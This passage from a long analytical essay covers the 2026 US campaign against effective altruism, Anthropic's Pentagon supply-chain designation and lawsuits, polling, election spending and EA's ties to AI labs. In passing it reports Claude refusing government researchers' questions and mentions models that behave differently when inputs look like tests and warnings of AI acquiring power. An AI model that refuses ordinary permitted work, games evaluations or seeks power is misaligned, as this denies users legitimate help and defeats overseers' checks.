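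Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair hearing. She quoted Hegseth's line about effective altruism and Trump's "woke" as evidence that the two men were punishing the company for its rhetoric and ideology. The insult therefore helped the government lose the case, because Lin would have had less evidence of retaliation if Hegseth had announced only that Anthropic had refused a standard contract term.

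The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing harm to "a single private company" against interference with the military during a war. In the final ruling, Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, read FASCSA as requiring only that the Secretary's concern be reasonable, not that the supplier be hostile. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA, like the other law, requires malicious intent.

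Lin had been much less alarmed by incidents of this kind. Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had met refusals because they were using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The majority was not persuaded that such fixes removed the risk. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

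Both courts could be right about the law, since the two laws define the risk differently, but they can't both be right about why the government acted. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* points out that the cases share the same facts and record, yet the D.C. Circuit found no connection between the exclusion and Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety. Some evidence supports that finding, since Anthropic had talked about AI safety for years without any penalty, and Hegseth's deadline was for accepting a contract term. But Anthropic's refusal to accept that term doesn't by itself explain why the government banned all business with military contractors, or why Hegseth announced the punishment online before anyone had done the paperwork. The refusal probably started the dispute, and Anthropic's publicity probably made the punishment so broad.

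At the hearing in May, before the government won, Katsas said that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. AI safety researchers have said the same for years. In November a think tank aligned with Trump cited Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI when it urged the court not to reopen the case (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). A person can believe that Claude might fail in battle without believing that AI might end humanity. It is harder to argue that unpredictability justifies blacklisting an American company but doesn't justify a law requiring its competitors to test their models.

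Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it. Morse's reason was that the court has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, which is a small number to base a prediction on.

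That request was still undecided in late November, and the Pentagon could use FASCSA to keep Anthropic out of its own contracts. Lin's injunction still blocked the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' other dealings with the company.

### Three weeks in September

Until September 2026, officials used "effective altruism" mainly against one company in a contract dispute. They then began applying the label to almost anyone who wanted AI to slow down.

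Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He warned that superhuman systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire "real power and resources". His posts had more than 150 million views within three days.

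Part of the warning is a forecast that nobody can check yet. The part about hacking was easier to believe after the attack on Hugging Face in July. Coxon also described what his colleagues believed, which an insider could know.

Michael answered Coxon on 10 September at a defence conference in Washington. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher’s AI Warning* (2026) quotes Michael on the danger of a "doom loop" in which fear of data centres and fear of change had "coalesced in one well-written tweet". But he also said that the free market and cooperation between industry and government could reduce the harms Coxon described, which makes this a fairly ordinary disagreement about remedies.

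The tone changed after the heads of the labs joined in. On 12 September Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon agreed. Their support made it much harder to dismiss the warning as one young researcher's panic.

Trump responded on Monday 14 September. "The robots will not be taking over," he told Nvidia's Jensen Huang. "The whole thing is a hoax." In a post on Truth Social he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) reproduces another post, in which he said that the people who warn about AI are the same people who warned about climate change. He called them "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause" and promised that the public would soon learn who they were working for.

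By the next day the Pentagon had posted its slogan, "Americanism, not effective altruism", across a picture of Trump saluting. The text above the picture promised that the United States would stay "AI DOMINANT". Singer writes in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that he first took the post for satire. It came from @DoWCTO, the account of the department's chief technology officer, Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic and was still fighting it in court. Scribner reported that Michael told Fox News the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian".

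The slogan reflects a real difference. Singer argues that distance doesn't reduce our duty to help people, and a nationalist can coherently reject that. But the difference matters much more for foreign aid than for AI. An AI system that escaped human control would endanger Americans along with everyone else, so someone who cared only about Americans would still have to ask how likely that was.

Two days later, *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Its allies in business made similar attacks. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, compared AI safety to Marxism-Leninism because, in his view, both let a small enlightened group restrict everyone else for their own good. Palantir sells software to the military and had moved its defence work off Claude months earlier.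 Sankar's comparison fits some proposals, such as a permanent global ban on superintelligence, better than a request for outside testing. It could also apply to AI companies, since a few companies building superintelligence without asking the public would also be deciding for everyone else.

Vance instead asked why the largest labs were begging the government to regulate them. This is a charge of regulatory capture, which can be made without mentioning effective altruism. The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, a supporter's account of the campaign, combines this charge with the ideological one by presenting Amodei's plan as a cartel that would give power to his "ideological bubble". It also accuses the movement of wanting "a U.N. for AI".

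In the week of 21 September, Altman and Amodei told the UN Security Council that no country or company could manage the risks alone. The same week, Axios reported that a memo attacking effective altruism was circulating in the White House. The memo called the movement catastrophist and its ideology globalist and cult-like, according to Yáñez-Richards's account of the Axios report for the Spanish news agency EFE. *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an Agence France-Presse article in Khaleej Times, says the memo also accused effective altruists of preferring "shrimp over families".

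"Globalist" is partly fair, because many people in the movement value foreigners' lives as much as their compatriots' and the labs' leaders had just asked for international safeguards. The remark about shrimp mocks the movement's concern for animals. Many effective altruists do want to spend money on animal welfare, and a voter may find that ridiculous, but it has no bearing on whether OpenAI can control its agents. Effective altruism was useful to the administration partly because it has so many features unrelated to AI safety that can be mocked.

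Forlini suggests that the administration had political reasons for the campaign: it feared losing ground to China, and it feared that a slowdown would hurt a stock market lifted by AI shares. Attacking an unpopular movement could discredit worries about AI before they led to legislation. The timing fits this explanation, since the slogan appeared two days after the labs' leaders had asked for restraint, but officials may also have believed what they wrote.

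### What the accord adopted and whom it left out

On 29 September, four days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Trump signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

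Two weeks earlier Trump had written that a clever president was the only guardrail AI needed, so the accord was a small retreat in substance. Amodei had asked for outsiders to monitor the labs, and the companies now accepted a form of outside checking with Trump's approval. They didn't accept the slowdown Amodei wanted, and a company can ignore a voluntary promise whenever it becomes expensive. The accord's name was also a concession of sorts, because it uses nearly the same word as the title of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about how such machines might destroy humanity. Trump had asked his followers to choose a grander term than "artificial intelligence", and his options included "Superior Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence".

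The dispute then moved to who should do the checking. Until then the labs had often relied on Bay Area nonprofits such as METR, many of them connected to effective altruism. Sacks said on his podcast that the work should go to professional auditors, not non-governmental organisations. The Washington Post concluded on 6 October that the administration was adopting some of the safety advocates' ideas while pushing the advocates aside. *川普盟友將提出AI危險警告的倡議聲音 變得邊緣化*, in World Journal, summarises the report in Chinese. Soon after Sacks criticised METR's ties to Anthropic, Anthropic announced that it would set up an outside evaluation team with Accenture, a large consulting firm. The timing suggests that his criticism had some effect, though Anthropic may already have been planning the team.

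This is the clearest sign that the label affected policy. The government still accepted that someone outside the labs should check them, but the label gave officials a reason to prefer some checkers to others. Part of that reason is sound, because an evaluator shouldn't share funders and friends with the company it examines. But a large consulting firm also has a conflict of interest if the company it audits pays it, and it may know less about AI models. Auditors are good at checking whether a company followed its own procedures, but finding out whether a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test is a research problem, and many of the people who work on it have some connection to effective altruism.

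In early October Trump added Sacks and Michael to a new Super Intelligence Force. Michael had already compared the philosophy behind the warnings about AI to a death cult. Brad Carson, co-founder of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, said Trump's allies were trying to smear anyone who wanted meaningful rules. He also said Congress was willing to legislate.

Elsewhere in the government, the label seems to have mattered little. In September, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called the dispute with Anthropic a "kerfuffle" that was over. Michael said he was glad that the company had "fixed their issues with the rest of the government", and maintained only that the military was different. If officials had really considered effective altruism a threat to the country, a department that wanted Anthropic's software could hardly have ignored it.

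The designation had not crippled Anthropic either. The company told Lin's court that it might lose billions of dollars in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers had anxiously asked it about the consequences. Yet its initial public offering on 19 November raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had ever raised in one, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The shares closed 17% above their offer price.

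The next morning Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk because, he said, "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do". He complained that Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development, which goes well beyond the two uses that Lin found the company had refused. In the remarks that Freedom Bunker quotes, he argued entirely from the terms of service and didn't mention effective altruism.

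## What the attacks did to public opinion, elections and the movement itself

If officials attacked effective altruism to make Americans worry less about AI, there was little sign by November 2026 that it had worked. The attacks may even have made Americans worry more. Forlini writes that anti-AI feeling seems to have grown since the administration's campaign began, and cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. But most of the polling probably took place before the campaign started, so it is poor evidence of a backlash.

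### What Americans thought before and after

Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. (An American political group discussed below has the same name.) According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. "Moderate" was the most common of the three answers and also the vaguest, since people who put the chance at 5% or at 40% might both choose it. Of those surveyed, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue.

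Singer dates the first official claim that effective altruism was behind Amodei's call for a slowdown to 15 September, the last day of the poll, when Emil Michael appeared on Fox News. Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and Trump's reply that the whole thing was a hoax had also just happened, and any of them could have changed respondents' answers. To show that the attacks on EA had an effect, a pollster would need to ask the same question before and after them, and preferably compare people who had seen the attacks with people who hadn't.

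Americans were pessimistic about AI well before September. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March and found that only 17% expected AI to be good for the country over the next decade, while 65% said the government had done too little to regulate it. Gallup (2026) reported that attitudes had worsened after two years of improvement, most of all among young adults.

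Two polls come closest to a before-and-after comparison, though their questions differed. In an Ipsos poll published in March, which Singer cites, 66% of adults agreed that AI development needed to slow down. In October, 64% told the Associated Press and NORC that AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The difference is too small, and the questions too dissimilar, to show a change in opinion.

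Fear of extinction might have risen over the summer, but the polls are hard to compare. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed from 29 May to 3 June thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. In Politico's poll, 37% gave one of the two strongest answers, but that poll covered all adults, and a person can see a "significant risk" of something without thinking it likely.

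By the end of September, officials had been attacking effective altruists for two weeks, and the public still mostly wanted what the safety advocates wanted. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, though people worried more about humans using AI to harm others. In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) described Americans in its September poll as wanting to slow AI down but not stop it. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly less than half said the same about competing with China, the administration's main argument for speed.

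Forlini reports a worry that the attacks would destroy the common ground that had started to form between the parties. Any effect would most likely appear among Republicans, because they are more inclined to trust the officials who made the attacks. In October about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about three-quarters of Democrats. But a gap already existed in the Politico poll, where 44% of people who voted on the right in 2024 wanted a pause, compared with 58% of those who voted on the left. The attacks may have kept some Republicans from becoming more worried, but none of these surveys could detect that.

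These questions are all about AI, so they don't measure whether Americans have heard of effective altruism or what they think of it. A voter could easily want AI slowed down and also believe that effective altruists are a cult. In that case, the campaign would have damaged the movement without helping the companies that want to build faster.

### Fear that rarely decides a vote

People who fear AI don't necessarily vote on it. In Jain's survey, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought it likely to end humanity but didn't name it. Some of them may have left it out because they doubt that a member of Congress can do anything about it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who expects AI to take his job and mentioned the film *Terminator*, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

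AI was becoming more important to voters. In June, before the Hugging Face attack, the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research questioned more than 6,000 people and found that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue, but it ranked only 29th out of 39 (Rogelberg, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, 2026). In October, 44% of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote, according to the Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues in that survey, just behind gun policy, and mattered more to supporters of Democratic candidates (54%) than to supporters of Republican ones (34%).

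### The money on each side

Meanwhile, some of the accelerationists who popularised the labels had begun spending on elections. Brockman and Andreessen's group, Leading the Future, is a super PAC, so it may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. By its own account, its network raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and began 2026 with $70 million in the bank. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) notes that the main committee's official filing shows a smaller sum, $50.3 million. The network also includes a nonprofit, Build American AI, which can run issue advertisements without naming its donors.

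Four people gave most of the money that outsiders can trace. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million together, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each. The total, $50 million, is almost as much as the main committee reported raising.

Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, launched Public First in November 2025 to oppose Leading the Future. Anthropic gave Public First $20 million in February 2026. Carson objects to people calling the group an Anthropic tool, and told the Associated Press that it had raised $30 million from non-governmental organisations before Anthropic contributed. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* describes Anthropic's funding of the network's election spending as indirect and links to a report that the company's donations can't be used to influence elections, so the tie may be looser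 than it looks. But donations for a group's other work can free its other donors' money for campaigns.

By late June, groups favouring regulation, which presented themselves as the underdog, had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections, compared with $22 million by groups favouring lighter regulation. The Intercept later found that the two largest networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries and then largely stopped. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Its reporter thought the industry had pulled back once it saw how the public felt about AI and data centres. Leading the Future's donors seem to have lost enthusiasm too, since the fund received no new money from April to the end of September, according to The Korea Times' *Silicon Valley faces Democratic reckoning after betting on Trump*.

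### Alex Bores and the orange jumpsuit

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, as its first target. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires large AI companies to report on their safeguards against catastrophes. In the autumn of 2025, he entered the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Bores (2026) recalls hearing on 16 November that the group would spend "millions" against him. Three weeks later, the group raised the figure to at least $10 million.

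Its first advertisement, in December, attacked the RAISE Act and linked Bores to effective altruism. It showed a news story saying "proponents of effective altruism" had attended a fundraiser Bores co-hosted for Governor Kathy Hochul, then a picture of Sam Bankman-Fried in prison. "I think I put him in an orange jumpsuit," Josh Vlasto, who helps run Leading the Future, told Politico. He said Bores belonged to a "doomer" ecosystem and the aim was to make him look like an outlier (*The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning*, 2026).

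Bores did have ties to effective altruism. In the last quarter of 2025 he received about $420,000 from donors affiliated with AI safety groups, many of which grew out of the movement. The movement's forum carried a post titled *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, and a commenter praised the "great EA-minded staff around him". But none of this connected Bores to Bankman-Fried's fraud, and the RAISE Act had support well beyond effective altruists, since both houses of the legislature had passed it by huge margins.

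Six weeks later the group changed the subject, saying in its second advertisement that Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars building and selling technology for ICE, the federal immigration police. He had worked for Palantir from 2014 to 2019. Bores says he never worked on its ICE contract and left because he objected to it, and he sent Leading the Future a letter demanding that it stop. The advertisement did not mention that Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's founding donors, had co-founded Palantir. Vlasto said that the issue would be "potent" in a Democratic primary and that his group runs whatever campaign is most effective. He evidently expected Manhattan Democrats to care more about deportations than about effective altruism.

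As AI safety donors spent heavily to defend Bores, his rivals could call him a company's candidate instead of a doomer. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, told him at a debate that he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic", as Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) reported in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*. The table gives the main outside spending, mostly as Transformer reported it.

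| Source of the money | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | More than $8 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of the Public First network | For Bores | More than $13 million |
| You Can Push Back, funded by the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC, backed by AI workers and people with links to EA and AI safety | For Bores | $2.5 million |
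| Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor | For Micah Lasher | At least $10 million |

Bores lost on 23 June, with 35% to Micah Lasher's 39% when most of the votes had been counted. The advertisements should not be credited with this result, because Lasher was the favourite from the start. He had endorsements from Hochul and the retiring congressman, and Bloomberg alone spent more on him than Leading the Future spent against Bores. On the prediction market Kalshi, Bores's chances rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% on the day before the vote. Lasher's also rose, from 61% to 68%, as the other candidates' chances fell.

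The attack may even have helped Bores by making him famous. *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, written by a supporter who had expected him to say little about AI because voters weren't thinking about it, says this changed after Leading the Future announced its plans. The money spent defending him seems to have made little difference, since much of it arrived late and polls in May already had him within four points of Lasher, about where he finished.

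Beating Bores did very little to stop regulation in that seat, because the winner, Lasher, had supported the RAISE Act and wants a national moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech he told both AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." Leading the Future responded with a statement about its priorities that didn't claim victory.

The group may have cared more about its effect on other politicians than about this seat. Adam Billen of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI regulation, thinks its goal was "to scare other legislators into submission", as the cryptocurrency industry had done in 2024 by helping to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown. Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator who works on technology bills, said she and her colleagues were nervous, but that the pressure had also made them want to help each other. It is difficult to know whether it worked, because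 legislators rarely announce that they have decided not to write a bill.

### The November election

In November Democrats won both chambers of Congress. According to an NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. In June only 6% had put the issue in their top two. Some of the rise may be real, given what happened over the summer, but the questions are also very different. Voters can call any number of issues a major factor but can name only two as the most important. NBC also asked about AI together with data centres, which people oppose for other reasons.

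Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress, a group funded by large technology companies, warned against confusing "an anti-Trump wave with an anti-tech mandate". He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the polling partly supports him. *ICE cost Republicans more votes than inflation did in 2026* (2026), from Strength In Numbers, a newsletter that runs its own polls, attributes the result mainly to immigration, prices and corruption. In the polling average it uses, Trump's net approval (approval minus disapproval) fell from +12 in January 2025 to −18.6 at the end of February 2026, then to −27 by 9 November. More than three-quarters of that fall happened at least six months before anyone at the Pentagon posted about Americanism.

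Opposition to data centres and support for AI safety can lead to the same vote, but they are different positions. Pew found that 61% of voters disliked political leaders who backed data centres near them and only 8% liked them. Many of these opponents are worried about their electricity bills and water supply. A company could satisfy them by building its data centre in another state and training the same model there. A researcher who worries about losing control of that model has no particular reason to care where the building is. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* makes the same distinction, calling them "two distinct channels of opposition". Anthropic needs data centres as much as OpenAI does, so a voter who wants fewer of them is not siding with either company.

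Some winners do hold both views. Abdul El-Sayed, the new Democratic senator from Michigan, wants a "full-on pause" in developing the most powerful systems and a treaty with China to ban superintelligence. He won even though Elon Musk's super PAC spent more than $5 million against him. He is the clearest sign that a politician can ask for what accelerationists call deceleration and still win, but Democrats were winning nearly everywhere that year. His party is also divided on AI, and Trump can veto its bills until January 2029.

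The new Congress also gives effective altruism's left-wing critics an opportunity. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, Torres (2026) welcomes the election result, announces a plan for an "anti-TESCREAL institute" and predicts that young progressives in Congress will be open to its message. Torres was also looking for funders, which is a reason to discount the optimism.

### Allies on the populist right

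Bannon and Sanders both called for limits on AI at the "Pro-Human Assembly", a conference held on 15 September, the day Michael attacked effective altruism on Fox News. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* says the conference brought together AI experts, industry insiders, watchdogs and lawmakers who wanted a much stronger response to AI. Humans First was trying to build the same kind of alliance.

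There are voters to whom such an alliance could appeal. In the Politico poll, slightly more people on the right wanted a pause (44%) than wanted AI development to continue (40%), so Trump disagreed with a large part of his own side. Backing local data centres was also three times as likely to make supporters of Republican candidates dislike a politician as like one.

The partners agree on little besides restricting AI companies. They can still support, for example, a bill that makes companies test their models before release, though for different reasons. Working together is harder when the plan depends on other countries. Singer thinks controlling AI requires global cooperation, whereas Bannon wants to deprive China of American technology.

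The administration's attacks were well designed to exploit these differences. A Bannon supporter who hears that effective altruists are globalists, and that some of them want open borders, may become suspicious of a safety bill he would otherwise like. But the attacks haven't silenced critics on the right. After the election, Daniel Cochrane of the conservative Institute for Family Studies said voters were ready to reward "whichever political party delivers on holding Big Tech accountable". His institute can make that argument without relying on effective altruism, and populists have good reason to make it without mentioning their effective altruist allies.

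### Whether to defend the name

Effective altruists could answer the attacks by explaining the movement, or they could continue the work without using the name. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, chose to explain. "People are curious to learn about us now," he told Agence France-Presse in November, and he conceded that the movement's ideas are strange enough for people to misunderstand them honestly. He insisted that EA is not the same as AI safety, and said that global health and development had for years received much more money (Khaleej Times). That is a good answer to people who think the whole movement is about AI, but it doesn't address critics who object to the influence of the part that works on AI.

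Robinson also said the movement was "on an up", pointing to attendance at its conference in New York in October. If so, the attacks at least didn't keep its supporters away. But people who travel to such a conference are already committed, so attendance wouldn't show whether talk of a cult had put off others who were considering the 10% pledge. The movement may also have been recovering from the FTX scandal anyway.

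Peter Singer's reply was angrier. He asked how an administration that had created a Department of Government Efficiency could oppose effectiveness. He pointed out that GiveWell says donors have given more than $2.6 billion to its recommended charities and estimates that this will save over 340,000 lives. The White House memo called him the movement's philosophical touchstone, which he thinks exaggerates his importance. It also brought up his most controversial opinions on unrelated matters without showing that they had influenced anyone in EA.

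Singer's defence is strongest on charity and less careful about AI. He says that in the 2024 survey 61% of effective altruists would spend the movement's resources on present suffering, and only 35% favoured long-term causes. Those figures are the average shares of money that respondents assigned to each cause, not shares of respondents. Most respondents split the money between several causes, so Singer makes the movement look more divided into camps than it is. He also says he has often criticised effective altruists for paying too much attention to extinction, but now thinks that controlling AI is no longer a long-term question, which is close to what many of the people he criticised would say.

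Agence France-Presse describes Dario Amodei as a key figure in EA's early days who now distances himself from it. A New York Times profile quoted by Torres describes his involvement in effective altruism and the rationalist community, and says he told a friend at Princeton in 2007 about a book predicting that machines would surpass the human brain. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a leading effective altruist who works at the company. Amodei had good commercial reasons to drop the label, because he had shares to sell to the public and the Pentagon was mocking his "defective altruism". But he kept the view that had provoked the attacks, and was still asking the industry to slow down in September.

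Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, now calls itself Coefficient Giving. Xataka, a Spanish technology site, lists the new name among the movement's setbacks, along with the collapse of FTX and the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI. The list implies that the renaming was a retreat, but the old name didn't mention effective altruism either. If the funder did hope to escape the label, it failed, because the Bull Moose Project and other White House allies attacked it under its new name.

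Members are divided too, or at least describe the movement in ways that would lead to different policies. Shanil Wijesinghe, who works for a Canadian nonprofit and attended the New York conference, called EA "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement". Someone who believes that can give up the name without losing much. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thinks it is good that EA has no leader or spokesperson, though he admits that, as a result, "sometimes the story doesn't get told". The person who asked forum readers to donate to Bores reformatted the post to make clear that it didn't speak for effective altruists as a whole.

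A charity that buys malaria nets has a good reason to stop calling itself effective altruist, because it gains nothing from a fight about AI and could lose donors over it. The choice is more awkward for groups that work on AI. Critics already accuse them of hiding who funds them, and a group that dropped the label but kept the same donors and staff would seem to confirm the accusation. It could avoid this by publishing its funding, whatever it calls itself.

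## Influence on the labs: founders, funding and the OpenAI board

The attacks on effective altruism assume that the movement has real power over AI companies. The Economist's leader in Hindustan Times assumes it too, and says that effective altruists "staff the world's leading artificial-intelligence companies". But a company can employ plenty of people who hold an idea without acting on it. Evidence of influence comes in four kinds, from weak to strong:

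1. Personal ties: people at the company know, fund or are married to effective altruists.
2. Stated reasons: whoever made a decision explained it with the movement's arguments.
3. A documented change: records show that the company changed a decision after effective altruists got involved.
4. A counterfactual: there is good reason to think the company would otherwise have decided differently.

Most accusations of influence rely on personal ties, because marriages and grants are easier to look up than what directors say to one another. Such ties don't prove influence, and the same is true of ties to accelerationists. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, founded a super PAC with Marc Andreessen, which shows that he has accelerationist allies but not that they have changed anything OpenAI does.

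### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded mainly by Elon Musk (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Effective altruists did not pay for its founding, but in March 2017 Open Philanthropy committed $30 million, to be paid in three yearly instalments of $10 million. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, took on oversight of the company's safety and governance work. He planned to visit OpenAI about once a week.

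This grant was general support, which OpenAI could spend as it liked, though people often describe it as a grant for AI safety. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) acknowledges that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing the state of the art. Open Philanthropy expected to do more good through the partnership than through the money. It wanted to be close to an organisation that was trying to build world-changing AI, did leading research and employed top researchers, and it thought only OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that description. It also thought that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

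Open Philanthropy's recorded reasons are recognisably those of effective altruists, including the willingness to spend a lot on a small chance of a very large effect. They explain why it wanted influence, but they don't show whether it got any.

Open Philanthropy had close personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then researchers at OpenAI, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for disclosing all this on the page announcing the grant, but the disclosure didn't make the two advisers impartial about their own employer.

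It is much harder to find a decision that the board seat changed. Open Philanthropy planned to ask, when it reviewed the grant, whether the partnership had made "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". OpenAI did move closer to Open Philanthropy's view on how widely to distribute AI, but it did so before the grant, so Karnofsky's presence on the board can't explain the shift. OpenAI had promised early on to distribute AI as widely as possible, while Open Philanthropy worried that some breakthroughs might need to stay secure. By 2017 OpenAI was publishing material closer to that view. Karnofsky's friends at OpenAI might have influenced the shift, as might anyone else who had made the same argument.

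A commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that Karnofsky was "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. The commenter also warns that it is hard to establish what difference any one director makes, which sounds right. The influence described is modest for a $30 million grant.

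The discussion also suggests that OpenAI didn't badly need the money, and describes Sam Altman's attitude as closer to "we'd love to have you. no worries if not". Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, had reached a similar conclusion within weeks of the grant. He reasoned that if the sum was too small to matter much to OpenAI, the company must have been getting something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, so others in the field would certainly have noticed it.

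Hoffman reversed the usual accusation, arguing that effective altruists may have influenced OpenAI a little, while OpenAI gained a good reputation among the people who might otherwise have opposed it. He was guessing at motives, but 80,000 Hours later encouraged its readers to work at AI companies.

### Anthropic's founders, funders and Trust

Anthropic has a much stronger connection to the movement. Seven former OpenAI leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded the company. Scribner cites Time magazine's finding that Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep ties to effective altruism, though neither Amodei has identified as an effective altruist. Karnofsky now works there. Its early investors included Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX.

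An investment shows that the investor liked the company's plans, but to show influence, a critic would need to find a plan that one of these investors made Anthropic change. FTX is the least likely to have had lasting influence, because it went bankrupt in November 2022 and any say that came with its stake passed to people whose job was to repay its creditors.

Anthropic's change to its own ownership is the more interesting evidence. In most companies shareholders elect the directors, who therefore have good reason to put profit first. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a class of shares, Class T, that belongs only to a trust with five trustees. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, but the shares let them elect and remove some of its directors. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trustees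 would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. The Trust was to reach that majority within four years, by 2027.

Anthropic must also notify the Trust of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. Anthropic meant the Trust for extreme cases and didn't expect it to interfere in ordinary business. For example, the Trust was meant to make sure that the company's leaders check a new model for catastrophic risks even when skipping the check would let them beat a rival to market.

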